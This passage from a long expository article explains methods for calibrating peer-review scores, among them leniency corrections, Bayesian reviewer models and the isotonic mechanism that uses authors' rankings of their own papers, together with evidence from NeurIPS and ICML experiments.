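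Nobody knows which ten proposals were best, so MacKay and colleagues compared how well each method explained the scores. Fisher's method left about half as much unexplained variation as plain averaging (4,388 against 8,602), although some of that reduction is automatic because it has ten more parameters. A Bayesian comparison that penalises the extra parameters slightly favoured plain averaging, with a log-evidence of −385 against −387 for the weighted method and −389 for Fisher's. MacKay and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, since the best-performing method changes with the prior assumptions. Even if the additive model is right, only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. Kenna, who worked on both papers, later wrote that the method takes luck "out of the equation", which is much more than this test supports.

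### Bayesian versions

Least squares applies each leniency estimate in full, even if the reviewer wrote only one review. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) has long used more cautious methods. John Platt, an area chair in 2002, introduced a version that penalises large estimates, and for the 2013 conference Hong Ge, Max Welling and Zoubin Ghahramani turned it into a Bayesian model. The 2014 organisers independently arrived at almost the same model, as they explain in a blog post, *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014).

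The model assumes that qualities, leniencies and private opinions each follow a normal distribution, with variances $\alpha_f$, $\alpha_b$ and $\sigma^2$. Only these three variances and the overall mean have to be fitted to the 6,000 or so scores. The estimates for individual reviewers then follow from the fitted distributions, which pull them towards zero. If the qualities of a reviewer's $k$ papers were known, the estimated leniency would be

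$$\hat b_j = \frac{k\,\alpha_b}{k\,\alpha_b + \sigma^2} \times \text{(average amount by which } j\text{'s scores exceed the qualities)}.$$

With the 2014 variances, this factor is 0.16 for a reviewer with one paper, 0.43 for a reviewer with four and 0.79 for a reviewer with twenty.

With the same variances, the model gives leniencies of −0.7, +0.5 and +0.2 in the running example, instead of −3, +2 and +1. The corrected averages are 4.3 for paper 1, 6.6 for paper 2 and 7.1 for paper 3, so paper 3 stays in first place. Least squares makes no assumption about how large leniencies usually are, so it allows a five-point gap between A and B. In the Bayesian model such a gap is very unlikely, and private opinion accounts for most of the difference. Paper 2 would overtake paper 3 only if the variance of leniency were more than two-thirds that of private opinion. Whether a correction changes this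 decision therefore depends on the variances, which an organiser has to estimate from the whole conference because six scores are too few.

A Bayesian model can also allow for reviewers who use a wider or narrower range of the scale. *Calibrating reviews of conference submissions* (Guiver, 2010) describes one built for KDD 2009, a data mining conference. In this model, a reviewer forms an impression of a paper's quality and compares it with a personal set of thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings. A generous reviewer has low thresholds, while a reviewer who rarely uses the extremes has widely spaced outer thresholds. The model assumes that reviewers' thresholds vary around a standard set.

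The KDD model also estimates how much weight a reviewer's stated expertise should carry. *Calibrating reviews of conference submissions* reports a score precision (the inverse of noise variance) of 1.29 for "informed outsiders" and 1.57 for "experts", so an expert's score deserved about 1.2 times the weight of an outsider's. For the grant panel, MacKay and colleagues had guessed weights that made a high-confidence score count about nine times as much as a low-confidence one. Confidence is not the same as expertise, but at NIPS 2013 reviewers' confidence did not help predict held-out scores. MacKay and colleagues also warn that their method rewards assessors who overstate their confidence.

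### Corrections for more than leniency

Roos, Rothe and Scheuermann (2011), in *How to Calibrate the Scores of Biased Reviewers by Quadratic Programming*, give each reviewer a stretch as well as an offset. Reviewer $j$ perceives the quality of paper $i$ with some noise and reports

$$y_{ij} = p_j\,(f_i + \epsilon_{ij}) + q_j, \qquad p_j > 0.$$

Roos and colleagues applied the method to a 2010 workshop on computational social choice with 57 submissions and 21 reviewers. The committee had accepted 40 papers, and using the method to choose 40 would have changed two of them. The ranking changed much more than the decisions. Nine papers that had tied with an average of 2.0 ended up between 11th and 35th place. The researchers had no independent measure of quality, so they could not tell whether the new order was better.

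Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, generalise this to $y_{ij} = g_j(f_i + \epsilon_{ij})$. For each reviewer, the organiser chooses whether the scoring function $g_j$ may be a straight line, a convex or concave curve, or any increasing function. The method looks for the qualities and scoring functions that explain the scores with the smallest sum of squared noise terms. Computers can solve this efficiently because the model adds the noise before applying the scoring function. If it added the noise afterwards, the problem for increasing functions would be intractable.

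More flexible scoring functions require more overlap between reviewers. If each reviewer's scores are a linear function of quality, without noise, Tan and colleagues prove that the scores determine the papers' qualities, apart from the zero point and unit, if and only if the reviewers are "doubly connected". This can be checked by treating each reviewer as a group and merging any two groups that have at least two papers in common, until no more merges are possible. The reviewers are doubly connected if one of the resulting groups covers every paper.

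The running example fails this test because each pair of reviewers shares only one paper. Each reviewer also gave only two scores, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Any qualities in the order 2, 3, 1 therefore fit the scores perfectly, so after allowing for stretch, the scores give no more information than a ranking.

Tan and colleagues simulated a conference in which 1,000 reviewers each read five of 1,000 papers, and measured how many of the true top 10% each method selected. They also tested the methods on real peer-graded homework from an algorithms course at the University of Hamburg. Each method had to pick the top half of the submissions for one assignment, and they treated the teaching assistants' average grade as the truth.

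| Method | Simulation, no noise | Simulation, with noise | Student homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40.0% | 39.2% | 80.9% |
| Roos and colleagues | 97.1% | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| Bayesian model of Ge, Welling and Ghahramani | 76.2% | 71.5% | 79.4% |
| Least square calibration, any increasing function | 91.7% | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| Least square calibration, straight lines | 100% | 80.1% | 82.2% |

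In the simulation, every correction beats the plain average by a wide margin. On the homework, the best correction beats the plain average by 1.3 percentage points, and the other three do slightly worse than it. On a second measure, the average quality of the selected work, three of the four corrections improve on the plain average. The simulation's assumptions explain much of the difference. The simulated reviewers' scales differed so much that the plain average found only 40% of the best papers even without noise. In the noisy version, the variance of the noise was about a sixth of the variance in quality, whereas at NeurIPS 2014 the two were about equal.

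The homework is also only a stand-in for research. Tan and colleagues could not test their method on real conference reviews because public datasets don't show which reviews come from the same person.

### How a correction can do harm

A reviewer typically handles between one and six papers at a conference, according to *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022). Estimating leniency from so few scores adds noise. Under least squares, if each reviewer reads $k$ papers, the correction multiplies the variance from private opinion by at least about $k/(k-1)$, even with the best possible assignment of papers. With four papers per reviewer and the NeurIPS 2014 variances, the correction raises this variance from 1.27 to 1.69. Uncorrected scores have a lower total of 1.51, which is 1.27 from private opinion plus 0.24 from leniency. The correction therefore makes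 the scores worse, and it starts to help only at about seven papers per reviewer.

The Bayesian model avoids this loss by shrinking its estimates, but by the same calculation, it reduces the error variance by at most about 6% when each reviewer has four papers.

A reviewer who is assigned weak papers also looks harsh. Suppose a neutral reviewer correctly scores four papers that are each one point below average. Adjusting the scores so that all reviewers have the same average would add a full point to each paper and hide its weakness. The Bayesian model also uses the other reviewers' scores, so it adds only about 0.13 points if each paper has two other reviewers who score it correctly. It still attributes part of the papers' weakness to harshness because the other reviewers' scores could also be biased.

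A reviewer's leniency may also vary from one review to the next. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the 2014 deadline were shorter and gave higher scores. If haste makes reviewers more generous, a single offset per person is the wrong model. Standards may also differ between fields, as the title of *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) suggests. These differences are hard to estimate because reviewers from different fields score few of the same papers.

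Even a perfect correction for leniency would change few decisions at a conference like NeurIPS 2014. Cortes and Lawrence simulated pairs of committees whose scores reflected paper quality and reviewers' private opinions in the fitted proportions, but no leniency. With three reviewers per paper, the second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first accepted. Adding leniency lowered that figure by about two percentage points.

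### What conferences reported

From 2002 or earlier until at least 2014, the NeurIPS organisers gave area chairs corrected scores alongside the originals, and the area chairs used both in their decisions. In 2014 the organisers also drew 1,000 sets of plausible scores from the fitted model and counted how often each paper ranked high enough for acceptance. This gave each paper a probability of acceptance, which shows the uncertainty that a single corrected rank leaves out.

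KDD's chairs likewise used their model to find submissions that needed further screening. Guiver says the model exposed biases caused by reviewers' different standards, but gives no detailed results because the data were confidential.

John Langford, a programme chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2012, wrote that "we experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful". Ding and colleagues quote this as an example of what happens when there are too few reviews per person. Langford does not say in this remark which method the organisers tried. If they adjusted the scores so that every reviewer had the same average, harm would be expected, and the result would be weaker evidence about Bayesian models.

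The difference in outcomes is consistent with how the conferences used the corrections. An area chair who sees a large gap between a paper's raw and corrected scores can reread the reviews, whereas an automatic rule would let any error in the leniency estimate affect the decision.

### Finding out more about the reviewers

Better estimates require more information than one conference's scores contain. Organisers could use authors' rankings of their own papers, or ask reviewers to predict each other's scores, as *Calibrating “Cheap Signals” in Peer Review Without a Prior* proposes. They could also ask people to rate the reviews, and rely more on reviewers with high ratings.

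Such ratings have the same weaknesses as the scores they are meant to improve. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) recruited 7,740 volunteers at NeurIPS 2022, who gave 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews on a scale from 1 to 7. The volunteers were authors, fellow reviewers, meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of several papers) and outside experts. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither scored them equally, they disagreed about which was better about 30% of the time.

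Goldberg and colleagues fitted the additive model to these ratings, with a separate leniency variance for each group. Leniency variance was 43% to 46% of the variance in review quality among reviewers, meta-reviewers and outside experts, and 78% among authors. The corresponding figure for the NeurIPS 2014 paper scores is 19%. The scales differ, and the 2022 ratings had no consequences for anyone, so the raters may have taken less care. Still, there is no sign that people are better calibrated when judging reviews than when judging papers.

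The study also found two biases that subtracting a constant from each rater's scores would not remove. The first is a preference for longer reviews. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, raising their average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 people to rate either a short or a long version. The long versions scored 4.29 on average and the short ones 3.73. If most raters share this preference, the additive model includes its effect in the estimate of quality.

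The second bias is that authors prefer reviews that favour their papers. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection. The two reviews were similar in length and had received similar ratings from other people. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average. A single leniency value per author cannot correct this, since the same author is generous to one review and harsh to the other.

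### Corrected decisions can reveal who reviewed what

Ding and colleagues suggest using the scores a reviewer gave at other conferences. This could overcome the shortage of data, but it creates a privacy problem at conferences that publish reviews and scores without the reviewers' names.

Suppose paper 2 has a single public score of 4 and paper 3 has a single public score of 8. Everyone knows that reviewers A and B each reviewed one of the papers, that A marks three points too low and that B marks two points too high. If A reviewed paper 2, the corrected scores are 7 for paper 2 and 6 for paper 3, and the conference accepts paper 2. If B reviewed paper 2, the corrected scores are 2 and 11, and the conference accepts paper 3. Any outsider can therefore work out from the decision who wrote which review. Without the correction, the conference would accept paper 3 in both cases, and outsiders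 could not infer who reviewed which paper from the decision.

As a remedy, Ding and colleagues study making the decision partly random. Suppose the two reviewer assignments were equally likely beforehand, and the conference accepts the paper with the higher corrected score only 90% of the time. An outsider who sees paper 2 accepted can then be only 90% sure, rather than certain, that A reviewed it. The drawback is that the conference accepts the paper it considers worse one time in ten. For two papers and two reviewers, Ding and colleagues work out the best possible trade-off between the risk of accepting the worse paper and the risk of revealing who reviewed which paper, and find that it is linear up to a certain point. They leave the case of a full conference, with thousands of papers and several reviews for each, to later work.

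## How the isotonic mechanism works and when authors would rank honestly

An author who submits several papers to a conference usually knows them better than any reviewer does. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) proposes that organisers ask authors to rank their own papers rather than score them, because every author would gain by inflating the scores. The organisers then change the review scores as little as possible to make them agree with the ranking. Su called this the isotonic mechanism.

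### Fitting the scores to the author's order

The author ranks the papers before the reviews come in, and the reviewers never see the ranking. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the papers' average review scores and let $\pi(1)$ be the paper the author ranks first, $\pi(2)$ the second, and so on. The adjusted scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the solution to

$$\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\pi(1)} \ge r_{\pi(2)} \ge \cdots \ge r_{\pi(n)}.$$

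Statisticians call this problem isotonic regression. If the review scores already follow the author's order, they stay the same. Otherwise, the pool adjacent violators algorithm finds the solution. The organiser lists the scores in the author's order, best paper first, and finds a paper that scored lower than the next one. Both papers get the average of their two scores and form a block. If a block's average is lower than the score after it or higher than the score before it, the organiser merges the block with that neighbour and gives every paper in the larger block the average of the block's review scores. The process ends when the scores never rise from one paper to the next.

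Su and colleagues give an example in which an author's four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Paper 3 is ranked above paper 2 but scored 4 to paper 2's 7, so the mechanism replaces both scores with their average, 5.5. The adjusted scores of papers 1 to 4 are then 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3, and no further averaging is needed because no paper scores higher than one ranked above it.

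One merge can lead to another. If the author had ranked paper 4 first, followed by 1, 2 and 3, the list would have been 3, 8, 7, 4. Averaging the 3 and the 8 gives 5.5, which is still lower than the 7 that follows, so the mechanism averages all three scores and gives each of those papers a 6, while paper 3 keeps its score of 4.

The scores add up to 22 before and after each adjustment, because averaging preserves the sum. An author can therefore shift points between papers but cannot raise the total. The reviewers alone set the overall level, so the adjusted scores keep a zero point, which a ranking lacks.

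### What an honest ranking adds

If the ranking is correct, the adjusted scores are at least as accurate as the raw ones in expected total squared error. This is because the lists of scores that agree with the ranking form a convex set that contains the true qualities. Moving a point from outside a convex set to the nearest point inside brings it closer to every point of the set.

The gain depends on how many papers the author has and how noisy the reviews are. Guo, Su and colleagues (2023), in *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership*, work out a favourable case in which an author's $s$ papers are equally good and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The total squared error falls from $s\sigma^2$ to

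$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{s}\right),$$

which is a reduction of 25% for two papers, 48% for four and 71% for ten. At the other extreme, if the papers differ by much more than the noise, the reviewers already put them in the right order and the ranking adds nothing.

A conference falls in between. With the NeurIPS 2014 variances and three reviewers per paper, a rough calculation gives a 12% reduction for an author who has two papers and knows which is better. That is about twice the largest reduction a Bayesian correction for leniency could achieve when each reviewer has four papers. The calculation assumes that one author's papers differ in quality as much as papers by different authors. If they are more alike, a correct ranking would help more but would be harder for the author to produce.

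### Why a false ranking costs the author

Suppose an author has two papers worth 8 and 4, and the reviewers score them correctly. An honest ranking leaves the scores at (8, 4). If the author reverses the ranking, the organiser has to average the scores, and both papers get 6. Whether this hurts the author depends on what the author values.

| What the author values | Honest ranking: (8, 4) | Reversed ranking: (6, 6) |
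|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of the squared scores | 80 | 72 |
| Number of papers at 6 or above | 1 | 2 |
| Highest score | 8 | 6 |

Squaring is a convex utility, meaning each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before. A false ranking pulls the scores closer together, but an author with convex utility prefers them spread out.

Su's theorem extends this to any number of papers and to noisy reviews. It makes three assumptions:

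- The author knows the true order of the papers, though not necessarily their exact qualities.
- The noise is exchangeable, so the author has no reason to expect the reviewers to err differently on one paper than on another.
- The author wants to maximise the expected value of $U(r_1) + \cdots + U(r_n)$, where $U$ is convex, never decreases, and is the same for every paper.

Under these assumptions, no ranking gives the author a higher expected utility than the true one.

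An honest ranking can still leave the author worse off in a particular case. Suppose two papers are worth 7 and 5, and the reviewers overrate one by 2 points and underrate the other by 2. The scores are then (9, 3) or (5, 7), with equal probability. With squared utility, an honest ranking gives 90 in the first case and 72 in the second, where the mechanism changes the scores to (6, 6). A reversed ranking gives 72 and 74. An author who had seen the scores (5, 7) would therefore lie, but before the scores are known, an honest ranking gives 81 on average and a reversed one gives 73.

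The general proof has the same structure. Number the papers so that $R_1 \ge \cdots \ge R_n$ are their true qualities, and let $z_i$ be the noise. Because the noise is exchangeable, reporting a false ranking $\pi$ has the same expected effect as putting the true qualities in the wrong order and leaving the noise where it was. For every $k$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i + z_i) \ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_{\pi(i)} + z_i),$$

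because the $k$ best papers have at least as much total quality as any other $k$ papers. The two sides are equal when $k = n$. Su shows that this relation still holds after pooling. The sum of the top $k$ adjusted scores is therefore at least as high under the true ranking, for every $k$, while the overall total is the same. By the Hardy–Littlewood–Pólya inequality, a list with this property has at least as much total utility for every convex $U$.

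Yan, Su and Fan (2025), in *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review*, extend the result to a broad class of models in which the noise varies with a paper's quality, as it does when scores cannot go above 10. They also simulated an author with four papers of quality 8, 7, 6 and 4 and calculated the expected utility of all 24 possible rankings. The true ranking had the highest expected utility, followed by the three rankings that swap one pair of neighbours, so a small mistake in the ranking should lower the author's utility only slightly.

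"True quality" in this theory means latent quality, which depends on reviewers' opinions rather than the author's. Suppose an author is convinced that paper 1 is better but expects reviewers in general to give it a 5 and paper 2 a 6. If utility is the sum of the squared scores, ranking paper 1 first would pull both scores to 5.5, for a utility of 60.5. Ranking it second would keep the scores at 5 and 6, for a utility of 61. The author therefore does best by ranking the papers as reviewers are expected to. The mechanism can reduce random error, but it gives authors no incentive to point out a mistake that reviewers share.

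### When authors want acceptances

If the conference accepts every paper with an adjusted score of at least 6, and the author only wants as many acceptances as possible, the reversed ranking is better because it gets both papers accepted, while the honest ranking gets only one accepted. The author's utility is no longer convex, because raising a score from 4 to 6 adds an acceptance and raising it from 6 to 8 adds nothing. Su recognised this problem in 2021 and left it open. The argument for assuming convexity was that high scores also bring talks and awards, which can matter more than acceptance alone.

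Authors are more tempted to rank dishonestly when they have more borderline papers. Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023), in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review*, describe an author with one outstanding paper and several borderline ones, whose best strategy is to rank the outstanding paper last. With scores of 9, 5, 5 and 5, for example, this ranking gives every paper a 6, and the author gets four acceptances instead of one.

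Real conferences have no sharp threshold, but their decisions do not fit the assumption either. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, plotted the share of papers accepted at ICLR 2021 and 2022 against their average review scores. The curve is S-shaped, rising steeply between about 4.5 and 6.5 and almost flat above 7. Points above 7 hardly improve a paper's chances, so an author can gain by ranking dishonestly to shift those points to a borderline paper. The theorem therefore does not apply to acceptance, the decision that matters most to many authors. Partly because of such manipulation, Su and colleagues recommend only low-risk uses of the rankings. ICML 2026 used the adjusted scores only to flag papers that might need more attention.

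Zhang and colleagues propose a different use of the ranking. In sequential review, the simplest version of their method, the conference considers an author's papers in the order the author ranked them and stops at the first rejection. With papers at 8 and 4 and a threshold of 6, an honest author still gets one paper accepted. Reversing the ranking would leave the author with none, because the conference would reject the weaker paper and never consider the other. Ranking honestly is therefore the best strategy for any author who values each accepted paper and values better papers at least as much as weaker ones.

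However, one unlucky review of an author's best paper also keeps out all the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe less strict versions, such as one in which a higher score for one paper raises the chance that the conference will review the next. In simulations based on ICLR data, sequential review needed about 20% fewer reviews than ordinary reviewing to select papers of the same total quality.

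Su points out that authors could also submit extra papers just to rank them last. An extra paper ranked last can never lower the scores of the papers above it, but it can raise them if reviewers score it higher than one of those papers. Very poor papers rarely score that high, so mediocre ones would work better, and they are harder to screen out.

### Why the questions have to be comparisons

Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, asks whether authors would honestly answer questions that are more detailed than a ranking. Each question divides all possible lists of true qualities into regions, and the author says which region contains the true list. The organiser then moves the review scores to the nearest point in that region. Su proves that authors will answer truthfully in every case that meets the assumptions above only if every boundary between regions is made up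 of pieces on which two papers have equal true quality ($x_i = x_j$). The answer can therefore depend only on which papers are better than which others.

"Is your paper worth at least 6?" does not secure an honest answer, because an author whose paper is worth 5 would say yes and have its score raised to 6. "Is paper 1 better than paper 2 by at least 2 points?" also gives authors a reason to lie. Suppose the papers are worth 6 and 5 and the reviewers score them correctly. The honest answer is no, which leaves the scores alone and gives a squared utility of 61. If the author says yes, the organiser widens the gap to 2 points, the scores become 6.5 and 4.5, and the utility rises to 62.5. Because the author prefers scores that are far apart, they benefit from reporting the order honestly but also from exaggerating the gap.

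Not every question made of comparisons gives the author a reason to answer honestly. In Su's counterexample, the organiser asks the author whether the papers' true order is exactly 1, 2, …, $n$. Suppose it is, but the papers are almost equally good. If the author truthfully says yes, the organiser pools all the noisy scores that break this order. After a false no, the organiser leaves most lists of scores untouched, so the scores stay further apart and the author is better off.

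A complete ranking is the most detailed question that passes the test. Coarser questions also pass, such as asking for the author's best paper or the top third. Yan and colleagues note that authors could claim that all their papers are equally good, so the organisers have to limit how coarse the answer may be.

The impossibility result covers only questions that must work for every convex utility. If the organisers knew an author's exact utility, other questions could work too. The result also assumes that the organisers move the scores to the nearest point that fits the author's answer, so it does not apply to sequential review, which uses the ranking differently. For some other noise models, Yan and colleagues prove only that each boundary must have the form $x_i - x_j = c$, where $c$ is a constant. They suspect that $c$ must always be zero and prove this for normal noise.

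### Papers with several authors

Most papers have several authors, who may rank their papers differently. The obvious solution is to run the mechanism once for each author and average the results. Guo and colleagues show that if all the authors share all the papers, each does best by ranking honestly when the others do, and no other equilibrium is better for any of them.

An author can gain by ranking dishonestly when authors share only some papers. Guo and colleagues give an example with papers worth 9, 8 and 4. In the three-author version, two authors wrote the first two papers together, and the third author co-wrote the second paper and wrote the third alone. Each author's utility is the number of points by which their papers exceed 5, which is convex. If everyone is honest, the third author gets 3 points, all from the second paper. If the third author reverses the ranking, that author's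 run of the mechanism gives both papers a 6. The third paper has no other author, so its score rises from 4 to 6. The second paper's score falls only to 7.33, the average of that 6 and the two 8s from the co-authors' honest rankings. The third author's utility rises to 3.33.

To restore honesty, Guo and colleagues divide the papers into blocks before the reviews come in. Every block with more than one paper must have at least one author who wrote all the papers in it. The organisers use only the rankings of such authors, and only within the block. This discards information. If each of three authors wrote a different pair of three papers, the organisers can use only one of the three possible comparisons. Guo and colleagues prove that for any truthful method of this kind, even one with different blocks for each author, some single division into blocks uses at least as many comparisons.

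Finding the best division is computationally intractable, but a simple procedure gets reasonably close. The organisers make a block of the papers by the author who has the most, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining papers. For ICLR 2021, they could adjust the scores of 1,936 of 2,964 papers this way. Requiring at least two authors to rank each block would protect against one author's mistakes but reduce the number to 1,086.

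This procedure gives the most prolific authors the most influence. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on the ICML 2023 ranking experiment, responds to the related worry that authors with many papers would gain the most. It argues that averaging each paper's score over its authors dilutes the influence of the most prolific ones. But averaging over all authors without blocks rewarded the third author for lying.

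Even with blocks, the theorem covers only one author who lies alone, not a group that agrees to lie together. It also assumes that authors care equally about all their papers, or more about the better ones. An author who led the paper worth 4 and played a small part in the paper worth 8 might willingly move 2 points from the second to the first.

### Nominations for best-paper awards

Acceptance thresholds matter less for awards, since a conference chooses its best papers from those it has already accepted. Wen and colleagues let each author nominate a fixed number of papers and use the adjusted scores to suggest candidates to the award committee. If authors may nominate only one paper each, their utility depends only on their highest adjusted score. Honesty is then the best strategy as long as a higher score is never worse for the author, even if the utility isn't convex.

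The reason is in the last row of the table above, where the highest score is 8 under the honest ranking and 6 under the reversed one. In the proof of the main theorem, the case $k = 1$ means that the highest adjusted score is at least as high under the true ranking as under any other, which is what any author who prefers higher scores wants. Taking part also cannot lower the score of the paper an author ranks first, because the organiser averages it with lower-ranked papers only when this raises its score.

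With two or more nominations, the proof again needs convexity. Wen and colleagues argue that awards meet this condition because even papers with very high scores seldom win one, so the chance of winning never levels off as the chance of acceptance does. They fitted logistic curves to data from ICLR 2019–2023 and NeurIPS 2021–2023 and found that the chance of an award rises increasingly fast with the score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a logistic curve is always convex where the probability is below one half, and awards are rare.

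Even with a single nomination, authors might prefer an award for a paper they led to one for a better paper to which they contributed little. Organisers would also have to keep the award rankings out of acceptance decisions, or the author with papers at 8 and 4 would again have a reason to rank them in reverse order.

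## Field experiments with author rankings at ICML, 2023 to 2026

The isotonic mechanism depends on authors knowing which of their papers are better. ICML has asked authors to rank their own submissions every year since 2023, but nearly all the published results come from the first year, when the rankings had no effect on decisions.

### What the 2023 rankings predicted

Just after the submission deadline in January 2023, Su and colleagues emailed every author listed on the 6,538 submissions. They asked those with two or more submissions to rank their own by perceived quality, with ties allowed, and told them that the rankings would not affect decisions. About 30% of the 4,505 eligible authors responded, providing 1,342 rankings that covered 2,592 submissions.

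Reviewers agreed with the authors only slightly. Before the rebuttal, when authors reply to their reviews, the papers that authors ranked highest averaged 4.80 on a scale from 1 to 10, and those they ranked lowest averaged 4.50. ICML accepted 38% of the top-ranked papers and 26% of the bottom-ranked ones. Authors had expected closer agreement. On average they estimated a 37% chance that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as high as their highest-ranked one, and this happened to 42% of them.

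Authors had ranked three of the six papers that won outstanding paper awards, and all three had come first. Of the 84 ranked papers that ICML chose for oral presentation, 69% had come first in at least one author's ranking. That figure is partly what chance would produce, because an author who ranks two papers at random puts each one first half the time, and a paper with several authors has several chances to come first.

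### Testing one review against the others

To find out whether the mechanism makes scores more accurate, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random and ran the mechanism on those single scores. They then compared the result with $y'$, the average of the paper's other scores. If the reviews are independent, any estimate $\hat y$ based on the chosen scores satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat y - y')^2 = \text{MSE}(\hat y) + \text{Var}(y'),$$

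where MSE is the mean squared error against the paper's latent quality. The noise in $y'$ adds the same amount to the error of every estimate. The difference between two estimates' proxy errors is therefore an unbiased measure of the difference between their real errors.

The raw scores had a proxy error of 2.57. The error fell to 1.97 when Su and colleagues ran the mechanism once for each author and averaged the results. The two versions that divide the papers into blocks had errors of 2.02 and 2.07.

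The fall from 2.57 to 1.97 is 23%, but this understates the improvement because both numbers include the noise in $y'$. Papers had about three reviews each. If every paper had exactly three, the raw proxy error would be 1.5 times the noise variance of a single review, so that variance would be about 1.71. The fall of 0.60 is 35% of that variance.

A conference bases its decisions on several reviews, not one. When Su and colleagues averaged two reviews before applying the mechanism, the proxy error fell by only 0.35, from 2.66 to 2.31. (They print this as an improvement of 9.4%, although the two errors imply 13%.)

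### How much of the gain comes from pooling

The mechanism averages scores that contradict the author's ranking, and averaging noisy scores can reduce error even if the ranking is worthless. Consider an author with two papers who ranks them by coin flip. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance of a review and $\tau^2$ the variance in quality among one author's papers. Half the time the ranking contradicts the scores, and the mechanism averages them. This removes the noise in the gap between the two scores, but it also removes the real gap. The expected squared error per paper falls by

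$$\frac{\sigma^2 - \tau^2}{4}.$$

A coin flip therefore improves the scores whenever reviews are noisier than the author's papers are different.

The table below shows the reduction in error for such an author, assuming normal distributions and $\sigma^2 = 1.71$. The middle column is for a ranking about as informative as those at ICML, in which the first paper is better by 0.30 points on average. It assumes that authors make mistakes as often on very different papers as on similar ones.

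| Variance in quality among an author's papers | Coin-flip ranking | Ranking as informative as at ICML | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 (as among all papers at NeurIPS 2014) | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.64 | 16% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.32 | 20% | 21% | 22% |

In every row, the coin flip achieves most of what the ICML-like ranking does. Authors probably make most of their ranking errors between papers of similar quality, in which case their rankings would add somewhat more, but still only a few percentage points.

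The observed gain for authors with two papers suggests that the lower rows are closer to the truth. *Rejoinder* gives these authors' proxy error as 2.55 before the mechanism and 2.17 after it, which corresponds to a reduction of about 22% in the real error. The comparison is rough because some of the reduction comes from co-authors who ranked longer lists.

Su and colleagues could have measured the effect of pooling by shuffling each author's ranking and rerunning the analysis, but neither their paper nor its supplement includes this control. In the closest test, they reversed the rankings of some randomly chosen authors and counted how many of the 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores were among the 81 that ICML chose for oral presentation. The overlap was 32 papers with the real rankings and 26 with a fifth of them reversed. So the rankings carry information, but the test does not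 measure squared error. The raw scores did almost as well, with an overlap of 31, but they had an advantage because the conference used them to choose the oral papers.

Squared error is also an odd target for a conference that has to choose papers. If quality varied as much at ICML 2023 as at NeurIPS 2014, the organisers could have cut the squared error of single reviews by about 57%, compared with the mechanism's 35%, by moving every score 57% of the way towards the conference average. This would have required no rankings and left the order of the papers unchanged.

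### Authors disagree with reviewers and with each other

An earlier survey lets us compare authors' rankings with their absolute judgments. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked authors at NeurIPS 2021 to estimate each of their submissions' chance of acceptance and to rank those submissions by scientific contribution.

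Authors' estimates of their papers' chances of acceptance were far too high. The median estimate was 70%, but NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of submissions in 2021, and the survey form gave the rate in recent years as about 21%. Estimates up to about 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level a higher estimate did not mean a higher chance of acceptance. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked.

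The rankings were more informative. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time. The decisions themselves were partly random, and the two committees in the 2021 consistency experiment provide a rough benchmark for the 34% disagreement. When the first committee accepted one paper and rejected another, ordering the two by the second committee's decisions, with a coin flip for ties, would reverse the order about 33% of the time. An author's ranking thus predicted decisions about as well as a second committee's decisions would.

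Authors usually expected reviewers to share their preferences. When an author ranked two papers and gave them different chances of acceptance, the higher-ranked paper got the higher chance in 93% of cases. In the other 7%, the author expected reviewers to prefer the paper that the author considered worse. Such an author would have a reason to misreport under the isotonic mechanism, because it rewards authors for predicting the reviewers' order.

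Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed 32% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues see this as an objection to the isotonic mechanism, which treats the author's ranking as correct. If there is a correct order, one of the two co-authors is wrong in each disagreement, so at least 16% of the co-authors' comparisons were mistaken. At ICML 2023, co-authors disagreed on 31% of pairs of papers whose review scores were within a point of each other and on 26% of pairs whose scores were further apart.

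The mechanism can tolerate some mistakes in authors' rankings. Su and colleagues simulated rankings that contained errors, using the Plackett–Luce model, and the mechanism still reduced the squared error by 9% to 14%, depending on the version. Pooling would account for part of that reduction too.

### Rankings and later citations

Comparing authors' rankings with review scores only tests whether authors can predict what reviewers think. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) used an outside measure, the number of citations the ranked papers received from July 2023 to November 2024. They could match 1,527 papers, which 797 authors had ranked.

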